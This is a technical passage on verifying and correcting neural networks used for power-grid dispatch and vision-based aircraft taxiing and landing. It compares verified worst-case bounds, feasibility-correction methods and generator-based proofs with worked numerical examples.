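g = 60 + h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃.

If engineers test it at demands of 65, 75, 85 and 95 MW, it recommends 65, 75, 75 and 70 MW, all within the limit. But at a demand of 80 MW, it recommends 80 MW, which is 2 MW over the limit.

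The crudest way to cover every demand is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 40, h₂ between 0 and 20, and h₃ between 0 and 10, so the output is at most 60 + 40 − 0 + 10 = 110 MW. This bound is sound but loose, because it uses the values of h₁ and h₃ at a demand of 100 MW and the value of h₂ at a demand of 80 MW or less, which cannot occur together.

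An exact answer requires a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Take h₂ and write z for its input d − 80, which lies between −20 and 20. With a variable b that is either 0 or 1, the following inequalities describe the unit exactly:

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 20b, h₂ ≤ z + 20(1 − b).

If b is 0, the inequalities force h₂ to be 0, and if b is 1, they force it to equal z. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the last two inequalities become h ≤ ub and h ≤ z − l(1 − b). The unit h₁ requires no variable like b because its input is never negative. Optimisation software can then search for the demand with the largest violation, which is 80 MW. As with Reluplex, the search gets slow when many units are undecided.

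CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's graph. For h₃, which is 0 at a demand of 60 and 10 at a demand of 100, this gives h₃ ≤ (d − 60)/4. The lower line passes through the kink with any slope α from 0 to 1, so h₂ ≥ α(d − 80). The formula for g adds h₃ and subtracts h₂, so a ceiling on g needs the upper line for h₃ and the lower line for h₂:

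g ≤ d − 2α(d − 80) + (d − 60)/4.

With α = 0 the ceiling is 110 MW, no better than before. With α = 1 it is 100 MW. With α = 5/8 the terms in d cancel, and g is at most 85 MW at every demand. In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, one layer at a time, until it has a single linear bound in terms of the inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes later versions that also search for the best slopes.

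Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at d = 90. If d is at most 90, h₃ is 0, and a slope of 1/2 for h₂ gives g ≤ 80. If d is at least 90, h₂ and h₃ are active, and g is exactly 70. The ceiling is therefore 80 MW, which the network reaches.

| Method | Highest output, MW | Excess over the 78 MW limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests | 75 | none |
| Exact encoding, or linear bounds with one split | 80 | 2 |
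| Linear bounds with the best slope | 85 | 7 |
| Interval arithmetic | 110 | 32 |

A verifier of this kind answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the violation is always at most 16 MW. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) use binary search to turn these answers into a worst-case figure. For the small network, the search starts with a range of 0 to 32 MW. The verifier proves that the violation is at most 16 MW, then 8, then 4 (for which it has to split), then 2. It cannot prove 1, because a demand of 80 MW gives a violation of 2 MW. The search ends there, since the worst violation must be 2 MW.

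Now suppose the verifier runs out of time whenever it has to split. It proves a ceiling of 8 MW but fails to prove 4 and then 6, and the search eventually reports 7 MW. This ceiling is sound, although no demand causes a violation of more than 2 MW.

### Exact worst cases for the DC approximation

The DC approximation makes the grid equations linear, so a mixed-integer program can include them along with the neural network. Venzke, Qu and colleagues did this in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) for seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 sample cases, trained five networks, each with three layers of 50 ReLUs, and averaged the results.

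Across all the grids, the worst case was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the samples. On the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload was 15.6 MW in the samples and 510.8 MW in the worst case found by optimisation. On the 300-bus grid, the largest generator violation rose from 474.5 to 3,658.5 MW. The networks for the 57-bus grid never overloaded a line, even in the worst case.

The optimisation also returns the loads that cause each violation, so anyone can check the violation by running the network on them. For the DC problem, the gap between the sampled and computed figures therefore comes from real failures that sampling missed. The worst cases were at the edge of the input domain, where random samples are sparse when there are dozens of loads. Venzke and colleagues found that a simple remedy is to train a network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use. On three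 of the grids, leaving out the outer 8 percentage points at each end of the range cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

These figures may not be upper bounds, because Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut to save time. If a ReLU was always active or always inactive in their samples, they fixed it in that state. They did this for 56.5% of the ReLUs. A combination of loads they did not sample might switch one of those ReLUs, and the true worst violation could then be larger than the reported figure.

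The exact method does not work well on the AC problem, which adds quadratic equations to the ReLUs. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier team whose search for the worst line flow on a 39-bus grid had not finished after five hours.

### Networks for the full AC problem

In work first posted in October 2025, Giraud and colleagues replaced the exact method with α,β-CROWN, which can split quadratic and other curved functions as well as ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool won the 2026 verification competition, whose problems include a set of power-flow networks.

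The researchers used test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. For each grid they generated 55,000 demand scenarios, with loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, and kept 5,000 of them for testing. They compared two kinds of network:

- A power network predicts the active power and voltage setting of each generator. A conventional power-flow solver then works out the state of the rest of the grid.
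- A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give the currents, line flows and generator outputs.

The power network needs the solver, so it is only 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the full problem conventionally, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the voltage network. However, its results always balance supply and demand. The solver works by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyze, so the verifier can bound only the generator settings for a power network, whereas it can bound every quantity in the constraints for a voltage network.

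The team trained each kind of network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an added penalty on the worst case. The ordinary training already penalised violations on the training examples. The added penalty uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on each violation over the whole input domain, and training reduces the average of these bounds. The method bounds a product of two quantities, such as voltage times current, by enclosing it between flat surfaces that depend on the range of each quantity. These surfaces fit badly when the ranges are wide, so training for the voltage networks starts penalising voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data and adds the generator limits only after 300, when the ranges have narrowed.

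The penalty increased training time by a manageable amount, from about 20 to 28 hours for the 793-bus voltage network. With or without the penalty, every network scored at least 95.8% on the measure of how close its generation costs were to those of the conventional solution.

The table compares the largest violation in the 5,000 test cases with the verified ceiling, in per unit.

| Network and limit | Ordinary: sampled | Ordinary: verified | With penalty: sampled | With penalty: verified |
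|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300-bus power network, active power | 0.00 | 29.73 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| 793-bus power network, active power | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| 57-bus voltage network, active power | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 793-bus voltage network, active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| 793-bus voltage network, voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ordinary 300-bus power network broke no active-power limits in the test cases, but the verifier could rule out only violations above 29.73 per unit, which is 2,973 MW with the usual base, or about an eighth of the grid's nominal load. The penalty worked best on the voltage networks. It provably eliminated line-flow violations for every load in the domain on the 57-bus grid, and it cut the ceilings on those violations by a factor of at least seven on the other grids.

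### Where the truth lies

The true worst violation is somewhere between the sampled figure, which the network does produce, and the verified figure, which it provably never exceeds. For many of these networks, that range is huge. For the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, the verified active-power ceiling of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 MW, or 29 times the nominal load of the entire grid. The network is very unlikely to come anywhere near this.

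Two things inflate the ceilings. First, the search often hit its time limit before converging (100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones). Second, the linear bounds are loose, particularly for voltage networks, where the verifier also has to bound the results of further nonlinear formulas applied to the predicted voltages. Some lines amplify any imprecision. Giraud and colleagues describe one with so little reactance that a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

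They also shrank the input domain towards a single point, with every load at 80% of nominal. For power networks, nearly all the ceilings fell almost to zero, and the largest was 5% of its original value. For voltage networks, large ceilings persisted even in tiny domains. A continuous function can't vary much over a tiny domain, so either the voltage networks break limits by a wide margin at ordinary loads, which the test cases do not suggest, or the ceilings are far above the true worst violations.

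Still, the sampled figures can't be trusted, because the DC results show that sampling can miss real violations many times larger than any it finds. The loads in the AC test scenarios also tend to rise and fall together, as they do in practice, whereas the proof lets every load vary independently. The 793-bus grid has 503 loads, each with an active and a reactive part, so its input domain has 2^1006 corners, and 5,000 samples with correlated loads will hardly ever come near one. Many of those corners are load combinations that no real grid would experience. A guarantee that excluded them could be tighter, but someone would have to correctly specify which combinations are impossible.

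It is also unclear how much the penalty makes a network safer rather than just easier to verify. For the 793-bus network, the ceiling on voltage violations fell by a factor of 150, yet the largest violation in the test cases rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Giraud and colleagues infer from the tighter ceilings and nearly unchanged costs that the network has learned the permitted region more precisely, but the test cases don't support that very well. Still, an operator who needs a guarantee can rely only on the ceiling, so a network that is easier to verify is worth having even if its true worst case is the same.

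The penalty also acts on the average violation over all components, so a few of them can still have large violations. In the 118-bus voltage network, it brought more than 70% of the generator violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator could still have a violation of 10.83%.

### Is 0.35 per unit good enough?

PJM (2026), which runs the transmission grid in a large part of the eastern United States, publishes the voltage limits its operators follow. The normal band is 1.00 to 1.10 per unit at 500 kV and 0.95 to 1.05 at most other voltage levels. At those other levels, operators have 15 minutes to correct a voltage below 0.95 and five minutes if it is below 0.92. At 0.90 they must act immediately and may have to cut customers off to prevent a collapse.

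Violations are measured from the edge of the permitted band. With PJM's usual limits of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, the guarantee of 0.35 for the 793-bus grid would therefore allow voltages from 0.60 to 1.40 per unit, or 207 to 483 kV on a 345 kV line. Even the violation of 0.05 found in the test cases would take a bus from the bottom of the normal band to the level at which operators must act immediately. A ceiling of 0.35 is a large improvement on 53.0, which was no guarantee in practice, but it is still too high for a neural network to run a grid unchecked. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling may have to fall further before widespread use.

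The ceiling applies only to the voltages that the network predicts, which may not be the voltages that occur. The predicted voltages imply a load at every bus, and this differs somewhat from the load the network received as input. For the 793-bus network trained with the penalty, the average mismatch at individual loads was about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power, compared with about 11% and 18% after ordinary training. Over the whole grid, the mismatches were 1.3% and 2.5%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. Adjusting a generator can absorb the difference at its bus, but nothing can absorb it at a bus with only customers, so the real grid would settle at different voltages from those covered by the proof.

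### Clamping the generators

The remaining ceilings on generator output are also large, at 4.66 per unit for active power and 6.72 for reactive power in the 793-bus voltage network. Giraud and colleagues argue that these matter less because operators control the generators directly and can clamp a setting, replacing any value above the maximum with the maximum. Operators cannot clamp line flows or voltages across the grid, which follow from the physics once the generators and loads are fixed, so those quantities need the stronger guarantee.

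This is a fair distinction, but clamping one generator also changes the rest of the dispatch. In the small example, clamping the first generator from 80 to 78 MW means the second must supply 2 MW more, through different lines. The ceilings on voltages and line flows were computed for the network's original output, so they no longer apply after the change. Such differences can end up at the slack, the generator in a grid model that makes up any gap between total generation and total load. In the DC study by Venzke and colleagues, the worst generator violation was at the slack in 18 of the 35 networks, and the worst line overload was on a line connected directly to the slack in 24.

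The same distinction causes more difficulty for power networks because the verifier covers only the generator settings, which operators could have clamped anyway. It does not bound line flows, and the test cases for the 300-bus power network contained line violations of 1.20 per unit after ordinary training and 1.77 after training with the penalty.

### What grid operators do now

No grid operator appears to have reported using this kind of verification for dispatch. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) calls formal verification "a primary barrier to grid deployment" and argues for smaller networks partly for that reason. Operators are interested in machine learning more generally. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists applications in operations and planning,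 including real-time recommendations for staff. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, which is less urgent than dispatch.

Operators already use simulation to check both the grid's present state and what would happen if equipment failed. PJM simulates the failure of individual pieces of equipment and requires voltages to stay within emergency limits after each one. In the EU, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires transmission operators to carry out such an analysis at least every 15 minutes. The verified networks assume that every line is in service, so their ceilings don't apply after a line has failed. Extending the guarantee would require a separate proof for each failure on the operator's list. The proofs also treat each moment on its own and leave out limits on how quickly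 a generator can change its output, which Giraud and colleagues name as future work.

An operator could run the same simulations at runtime to check each recommendation from a neural network. There would be time for this, since the neural network is still at least 40 times as fast as the conventional method even with a power-flow calculation included. But when a recommendation fails the check, the operator still needs a feasible one within minutes.

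## Power-grid dispatch: correcting outputs so that they obey the limits

Engineers can correct each of a network's recommendations before anyone uses it, instead of proving how badly the network can break the limits. The network proposes a dispatch, and a further calculation adjusts it to meet demand and stay within the limits. The correction supplies the replacement dispatch, which a runtime check that rejects a recommendation has to get from a fallback. Several groups published such methods for power grids in 2026. Some of these methods always end at a feasible dispatch. Others only get closer to one with each step, although their papers also mention guarantees.

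### Why penalties are not enough

Suppose demand is 100 MW and two generators can produce up to 60 and 70 MW. A neural network outputs a dispatch of 75 and 30 MW. The first generator would be 15 MW over its limit, and the total would exceed demand by 5 MW. Clamping the first generator to 60 MW would leave customers 10 MW short. In a feasible dispatch, the first generator produces between 30 and 60 MW and the second produces the rest. The feasible dispatch nearest to the network's output is 60 and 40 MW.

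The simplest way to discourage proposals that break the limits is to penalise them during training. If the first generator costs $20 per MWh and the second $30, every megawatt shifted to the first saves $10 an hour. If training adds a penalty of λ times the square of the first generator's excess over its 60 MW limit, cost plus penalty is lowest when the excess is 5/λ MW. Even a perfectly trained network would then overload the first generator by 5 MW with λ = 1 and by 0.5 MW with λ = 10. A heavier penalty reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it, and a real network also makes errors.

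Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, trained neural networks to control the solar panels on a 129-bus distribution network, which carries power from a substation to customers. A neural network that only imitated the best dispatch came within 0.43% of the lowest cost, but only 8.8% of its test dispatches obeyed the limits. The best dispatch often lies right on a limit, so a tiny error in the wrong direction breaks it. Adding penalties for breaking limits raised the share that obeyed them to 69.4%.

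Results like these can look better than they are when judged only by cost. In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a penalty-trained network for a 118-bus grid found solutions that cost 2.24% less than the conventional optimum. This was possible only because the solutions violated, on average, 141 of the 236 equations that balance supply and demand.

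### Completing the equations

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) introduced a method that enforces the equations first and then corrects violations of the limits. The network predicts only some of the quantities, and a completion step calculates the rest from the equations. In the example, the network proposes 75 MW for the first generator, and completion sets the second to 25 MW. A correction step then moves the first generator's output in the direction that reduces the squared excess, and adjusts the second to compensate. With a step size that halves the excess each time, the first generator's output falls to 67.5 MW, then 63.75 MW, and reaches 60.47 MW after five steps. Supply equals demand at every step, but the first generator is still 0.47 MW over its 60 MW limit.

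On an AC grid, a power-flow solver does the completion, as it did for Giraud and colleagues' power networks. Their voltage networks were faster, but *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) shows, for four kinds of network, that small voltage errors can produce large imbalances between supply and demand. The solver removes the imbalance to within its numerical tolerance, but *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) points out that it does not enforce the limits. A method still has to use any violations it finds to revise the dispatch.

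Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a 57-bus grid with five correction steps. The average violations rounded to 0.00 per unit, and the method was about ten times as fast as a conventional solver. But in three of the 100 test cases, the dispatch cost up to 5.51% less than the optimum because it slightly violated the constraints. The correction steps provably converge only when the constraints are linear. For other problems, Donti and colleagues rely on the network's proposal being nearly feasible before correction.

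Zhang and colleagues could not train DC3 on a larger, 189-bus grid because the correction steps needed more memory than their graphics card had. Their own method keeps the completion step but uses a faster power-flow solver and relies only on penalties to discourage limit violations. On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation in each case averaged only 0.00008 per unit, and the cost was 0.06% above the optimum. But on an 89-bus grid, the network broke an average of about two of the 646 limits per case. The method guarantees that supply and demand balance, again to within the solver's tolerance, but not that the limits are met.

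### The nearest feasible dispatch

Projection directly replaces a proposal with the nearest feasible point, which in the example is 60 and 40 MW. This works well when the feasible set is convex (any weighted average of feasible dispatches is also feasible), because there is then exactly one nearest point and standard software can find it. The feasible set is convex in the DC approximation.

The AC feasible set is not convex, so an infeasible output may have several nearest feasible points. For example, the centre of the ring of permitted voltages is equally far from every point on the ring's inner edge. *GridSFM* (2026) proves that the projection is unique only within a certain distance of a feasible point. The feasible set can also consist of separate pieces. If the best dispatch jumps from one piece to another as demand rises, a neural network whose output changes smoothly has to pass through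 infeasible dispatches.

### Moving towards a known feasible dispatch

Zhu and colleagues use bisection to move from a dispatch they know to be feasible towards the network's proposal, rather than looking for the nearest feasible point. Suppose the known dispatch is 40 and 60 MW and the proposal, after completion, is 75 and 25 MW. The program first tries the midpoint, 57.5 and 42.5 MW, which is feasible. It then tries points between that and the proposal. The dispatch fails with the first generator at 66.25 MW and again at 61.88 MW, but passes at 59.69 MW.

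The program always keeps the last dispatch that passed, so it can stop at any time with a feasible one. This holds even if the feasible set is not convex and the line between the two points leaves and re-enters it. The method needs a known feasible dispatch for every situation, since a dispatch of 40 and 60 MW does not meet a demand of 110 MW. Earlier researchers trained a second network to supply one, but had no guarantee that its answer was feasible.

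Zhu and colleagues instead derive a linear formula that turns the current loads and available sunshine into a feasible dispatch. They first construct a smaller, convex set that lies entirely inside the true feasible set. An optimisation program, run once in advance, then chooses the formula's coefficients so that the result stays inside the smaller set, with the largest possible margin, for every load and every level of sunshine in a stated range.

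On the 129-bus grid, bisection made all of the test dispatches feasible and took 7.1 milliseconds per correction, while finding the nearest feasible dispatch with a conventional solver took 158.8 milliseconds. The bisected dispatches cost 3.7% more than the optimum, compared with 3.4% for the nearest ones. Most of that extra cost came from training with penalties, since the neural network's dispatches already cost 3.2% more than the optimum before correction.

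The guarantee holds only for the stated range of loads and sunshine, and only for networks in which the lines branch out from one substation without forming loops. Transmission grids have loops, so they would need a different formula and proof.

### Repeated linearisation

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, deal with curved constraints by pretending that they are straight. At each step, the method replaces every constraint with its best linear approximation at the current point, moves towards satisfying the approximations, and then makes new ones. The formula is

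yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ).

Here yₖ is the list of outputs after k steps, and r lists how much each constraint is violated, with 0 for those that hold. J is a table of the rates at which each constrained quantity changes with each output. I is the identity matrix, and ε is a positive number that damps the step.

In the example, the constrained quantities are the total output, the first generator's output and the second's, so J has the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proposal of 75 and 30 MW gives r = (5, 15, 0). With ε = 1, the first step gives 68.13 and 30.63 MW, and the second gives 65.39 and 31.95 MW. The dispatch is 60.95 and 38.31 MW after ten steps, and 60.13 and 39.77 MW after twenty. It approaches 60 and 40 MW, closing about 18% of the remaining distance at each step, but never reaches them exactly.

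Without damping, the formula has no answer when there are more constraints than outputs, as in this example, because the matrix JJᵀ then has no inverse. Each step would also have to run parallel to the boundary of every constraint that already holds, and such steps may never reach the feasible set if the boundaries are curved.

The method still takes satisfied constraints into account. On a 118-bus grid, its dispatch cost 0.20% more than the optimum, compared with 2.11% more for a variant that ignores constraints until they are violated. Cheap generators tend to run close to their limits, and a step that ignores those limits can shift production to more expensive generators.

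Using every constraint at every step is slow, however, so Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, leave out the limits on lines that are far from overloaded. Their recommended version uses a limit only if the flow is at least 80% of the line's rating. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines with a flow limit at each end, or 372 limits. Screening left an average of 21.5 limits at each step and cut the time per case from 34.4 to 6.1 milliseconds.

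Most of that saving comes from taking 100 steps instead of 500. Without screening, 100 steps took 7.5 milliseconds, but all 200 test dispatches cost less than the conventional solution, a clear sign that they were infeasible. With screening, the violations after 100 steps were comparable to those of the unscreened version after 500. The largest were 0.0022 for the equations and 0.026 for the limits. With the usual base of 100 MW, a violation of 0.026 at a generator would be 2.6 MW.

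### What the theorem covers

Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total violation, measured as half the sum of the squared violations, shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The proof assumes that the constrained quantities and the slope of the total violation both change at a limited rate as the outputs change. It also assumes that wherever a violation remains, the slope is steep enough to keep the correction from getting stuck there.

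The AC problem does not meet these assumptions in general. If a network predicts each voltage as a point in a plane, the correction cannot move a point at the centre of the ring. The voltage there is far too low, but the slope of its squared size is zero in every direction, so the formula gives a step of zero. The 118-bus experiment avoids this problem by predicting each voltage's size and angle, but the balance equations still contain products of voltages, whose slopes grow without limit. Goertzen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions do not directly cover AC optimal power flow when the outputs are unrestricted. The assumptions might hold in the region the steps pass through, but that would need its own proof.

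The theorem also requires ε to be more than half of a constant L, which limits how fast the slope of the total violation can change. One of the equations in the 118-bus problem sets a reference angle to zero. As written, that equation alone makes L at least 1, so ε would have to exceed 0.5, but the 100-step networks used 0.1. The method can still work when ε is too small for the theorem. The two-generator example converges with ε = 1, although the theorem requires more than 1.5. But the evidence that the method works on the 118-bus grid comes from 200 test cases, not from the theorem.

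Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees a feasible dispatch only in the limit of infinitely many steps. An engineer could compensate by aiming for 59 MW instead of 60 and adding a runtime check against the real limit. The important measure is then how often a dispatch fails the check.

*Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) shows that a method with a convergence proof can still fail on a hard problem. On a 57-bus grid with 576 constraints, a competing method with formal convergence guarantees ended with violations above 10¹⁵, and two other competing methods failed to converge. Researchers don't always get the best results from competing methods, but DC3 reproduced its published accuracy in the same test, with a largest violation of 0.0053.

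Aebersold and colleagues' own method reached 0.0015. It applies a damped correction step like that of HardNet++, once per training round and up to ten times in use. If one step leaves a constraint badly violated, training increases the penalty on that constraint, so the network learns to propose dispatches that are easy to correct. When the researchers trained a network with penalties alone and added the same correction only afterwards, none of its dispatches were feasible.

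### A conventional solver as the final step

Another option is to have a conventional optimisation program find a feasible dispatch near the network's proposal. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, did this for grids with 118 and 9,241 buses. They first solve the quick DC approximation. The network then predicts how the generator settings should change to suit the AC equations, and the optimisation program looks for a low-cost dispatch that is close to this prediction and meets every constraint.

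On the larger grid, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for solving the whole problem conventionally. Every test dispatch was feasible, and the average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. Chen and colleagues also replaced the optimisation program with a power-flow solver, which cut the time to 0.2 seconds but did not enforce the limits. The largest violation in each case then averaged 0.66 per unit, or 66 Mvar of reactive power on their 100 MVA base. DC3 failed completely on this grid because an untrained network proposes more or less random settings. The power-flow solver could not find a solution for any of them, so the network had nothing to learn from.

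| Method | Grid | Violations left | Cost above optimum | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection (Zhu and colleagues) | 129 buses, no loops | None | 3.7% | 8 ms |
| Completion and penalties (Zhang and colleagues) | 118 buses | 0.00008 on average | 0.06% | 0.08 ms |
| Screened HardNet++ (Goertzen and colleagues) | 118 buses | Comparable to 0.026 at most | 0.18% | 6.1 ms |
| Network, then power flow (Chen and colleagues) | 9,241 buses | 0.66 on average | 0.60% | 0.2 s |
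| Network, then optimisation (Chen and colleagues) | 9,241 buses | None | 0.07% | 5 s |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the groups used different test cases and computers, and the two 118-bus grids are different versions. Still, on the large grid, guaranteeing feasibility removed most of the network's speed gain. The table also doesn't show one advantage of the solver, which is that it reports when it fails to find a solution, whereas a fixed number of correction steps always produces a dispatch, feasible or not.

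The network's speed advantage depends on which conventional solving time it is compared with. Goertzen and colleagues report that their conventional solver took 11.4 seconds per case on 118 buses, which would make the corrected network about 1,900 times as fast. But Chen and colleagues needed only 8 seconds with the same solver on a grid 78 times as large, and Zhang and colleagues' solver took about 0.06 seconds per case on their 118-bus grid, which would make the network about ten times as fast. The network's time of 6.1 milliseconds is also an average over 200 cases run together, which took about 1.2 seconds in total. For a single dispatch every five minutes, a conventional solver is fast enough on any of these grids. The networks are more useful when an operator wants to examine thousands of scenarios.

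### The same case in a different batch

To save time, Screened HardNet++ uses one list of line limits for a whole batch of cases, and a limit stays on the list if any case comes close to it. The list affects the direction of each step, so the corrected dispatch for one case can depend on which other cases are in the batch.

This is a problem for traceability. If an investigator reruns a single case to find out why the system recommended a certain dispatch, the inputs and the network are the same, but the list of limits may be shorter and the answer slightly different. Either the record would have to include the whole batch, or the operator would have to run each case that matters in its own batch, which would be slower. The order of the cases has no effect apart from rounding, and a proposal that already satisfies every constraint is unchanged in any batch.

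### What a feasible dispatch leaves open

All of these methods correct the dispatch using a model of the system. Aebersold and colleagues note that if the model is inaccurate, the output will satisfy the wrong constraints. For example, if a line's owner has lowered its rating from 500 to 450 MW but the database still lists 500, the correction can put 500 MW on the line and report no violation.

A feasible dispatch may also become infeasible when equipment fails. In the two-generator example, 60 and 40 MW satisfies every constraint, but if the first generator trips, the second can supply only 70 of the 100 MW. Chen and colleagues tested their faster method, the one with the power-flow solver, on the 9,241-bus grid with one line removed at a time. The average violation hardly changed, from 0.66 per unit to between 0.64 and 0.68. However, they counted only outages for which the DC approximation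 had a solution and the power-flow equations were numerically well behaved. That excluded 11% of the randomly chosen outages and 13% of those on the most heavily loaded lines, and the excluded cases may well be the ones an operator most needs to know about.

Like the verified ceilings, these corrections don't account for how quickly a generator can change its output. If the second generator is now producing 20 MW and can add only 10 MW in five minutes, it can't reach 40 MW in time for the next dispatch. A grid can also satisfy every steady-state limit and still become unstable after a short circuit, so operators have to simulate the seconds after one separately.

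## Runway detection from cameras: statistical guarantees where no formal specification exists

A vision-based landing system uses an onboard camera to estimate where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and passes the estimate to the pilot or autopilot. Similar systems follow the centreline while an aircraft taxis. For collision avoidance and power grids, engineers could state exactly which inputs a proof covered, because the inputs were distances, speeds and loads. The input to a vision-based system is an image, and nobody has managed to define mathematically which images show a runway. Some researchers have therefore proved properties only for the images that a learned image generator can produce. Others use statistics to bound how often the system is wrong.

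### From a picture to a position

Airliners can already land using satellite navigation or radio signals from equipment at the airport. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) points out that a camera would not depend on the ground equipment, or directly on satellites. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public set of runway images, also notes that aircraft may one day fly with a single pilot, who might not manage every landing task alone.

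*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three stages. First, a neural network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the runway. The second stage finds features inside the box, such as the runway's corners. The third uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from where the corners appear in the image and their recorded real-world positions.

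A specification for the first stage would have to require that, for every image showing a runway, the box contains the whole runway. The difficulty is defining which images show a runway. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of more than three million numbers, and the same runway produces a different list whenever the light changes or an aircraft leaves new tyre marks. Nobody knows a formula that uses those numbers to distinguish runways from motorways. A verifier can prove that small changes to one photograph don't alter the output, but that proof doesn't cover the effect of a low sun, which changes almost every pixel at once.

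Engineers can at least write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes how European regulators adapted it for aviation. Bougacha and colleagues' domain covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 m before the runway, within 3 degrees of the centreline and at a vertical angle of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The weather must be clear and the runway threshold must have standard markings. Other instruments can check the aircraft's position and angle in flight. But a verifier cannot use these conditions as the input domain of a network that receives only the image, because they constrain the aircraft and the weather, not the pixels.

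### A proof for generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to use formal proof on a taxiing aircraft. (This is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They studied a network known as TaxiNet, which receives images from a camera on the wing of a simulated Cessna. It estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway in degrees. A formula then sets the steering angle:

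φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 m from the centreline and parallel to it would steer 3.7 degrees back towards it.

TaxiNet works on a greyscale version of the image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The researchers trained a second network, the generator, to produce such images from four numbers: p, θ and two with no fixed meaning that account for variation such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200 m stretch of runway, in competition with a third network trained to distinguish its images from the simulator's. The researchers then simplified the generator so that a verifier could handle it, and connected its output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128, so its input domain is easy to write down.

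The proof divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that TaxiNet could output in response to any generated image, and the equations of motion gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. This established the closed-loop property that an aircraft starting anywhere on the 20 m wide runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. A second calculation, for heading errors of up to 10 degrees, showed that the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably don't have time to turn.

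These results hold for every image the generator can produce, but they apply to a real runway only if the generator can produce what a real camera would see. Katz and colleagues tested this by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The test exposed a weakness in an alternative generator, which seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would not have covered how TaxiNet reacts to a dash. But the training images came from a simulator, so the test could not reveal anything the simulator leaves out. The researchers also cut the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends. That was reasonable, but it means the generator's limitations partly determined what the proof covers.

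Later work has improved the proofs more than the evidence that they apply to real camera images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced the error that builds up when a verifier treats each time step separately. On the taxiing problem, the earlier method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaced the generator's two inputs that had no physical meaning with physical quantities such as lighting, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers. Its smallest taxiing generator has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen simulator images more closely than the 2021 generator, which has 232,000.

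Akinwande and colleagues applied their proofs to a different problem, a car that has to brake before an obstacle. For greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels from an older generator, they settled all 10,000 cells in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, and 6,536 of the cells were safe. For colour images from their own generator, 1,825 cells were still unsettled after 550 hours. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

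### How conformal prediction works

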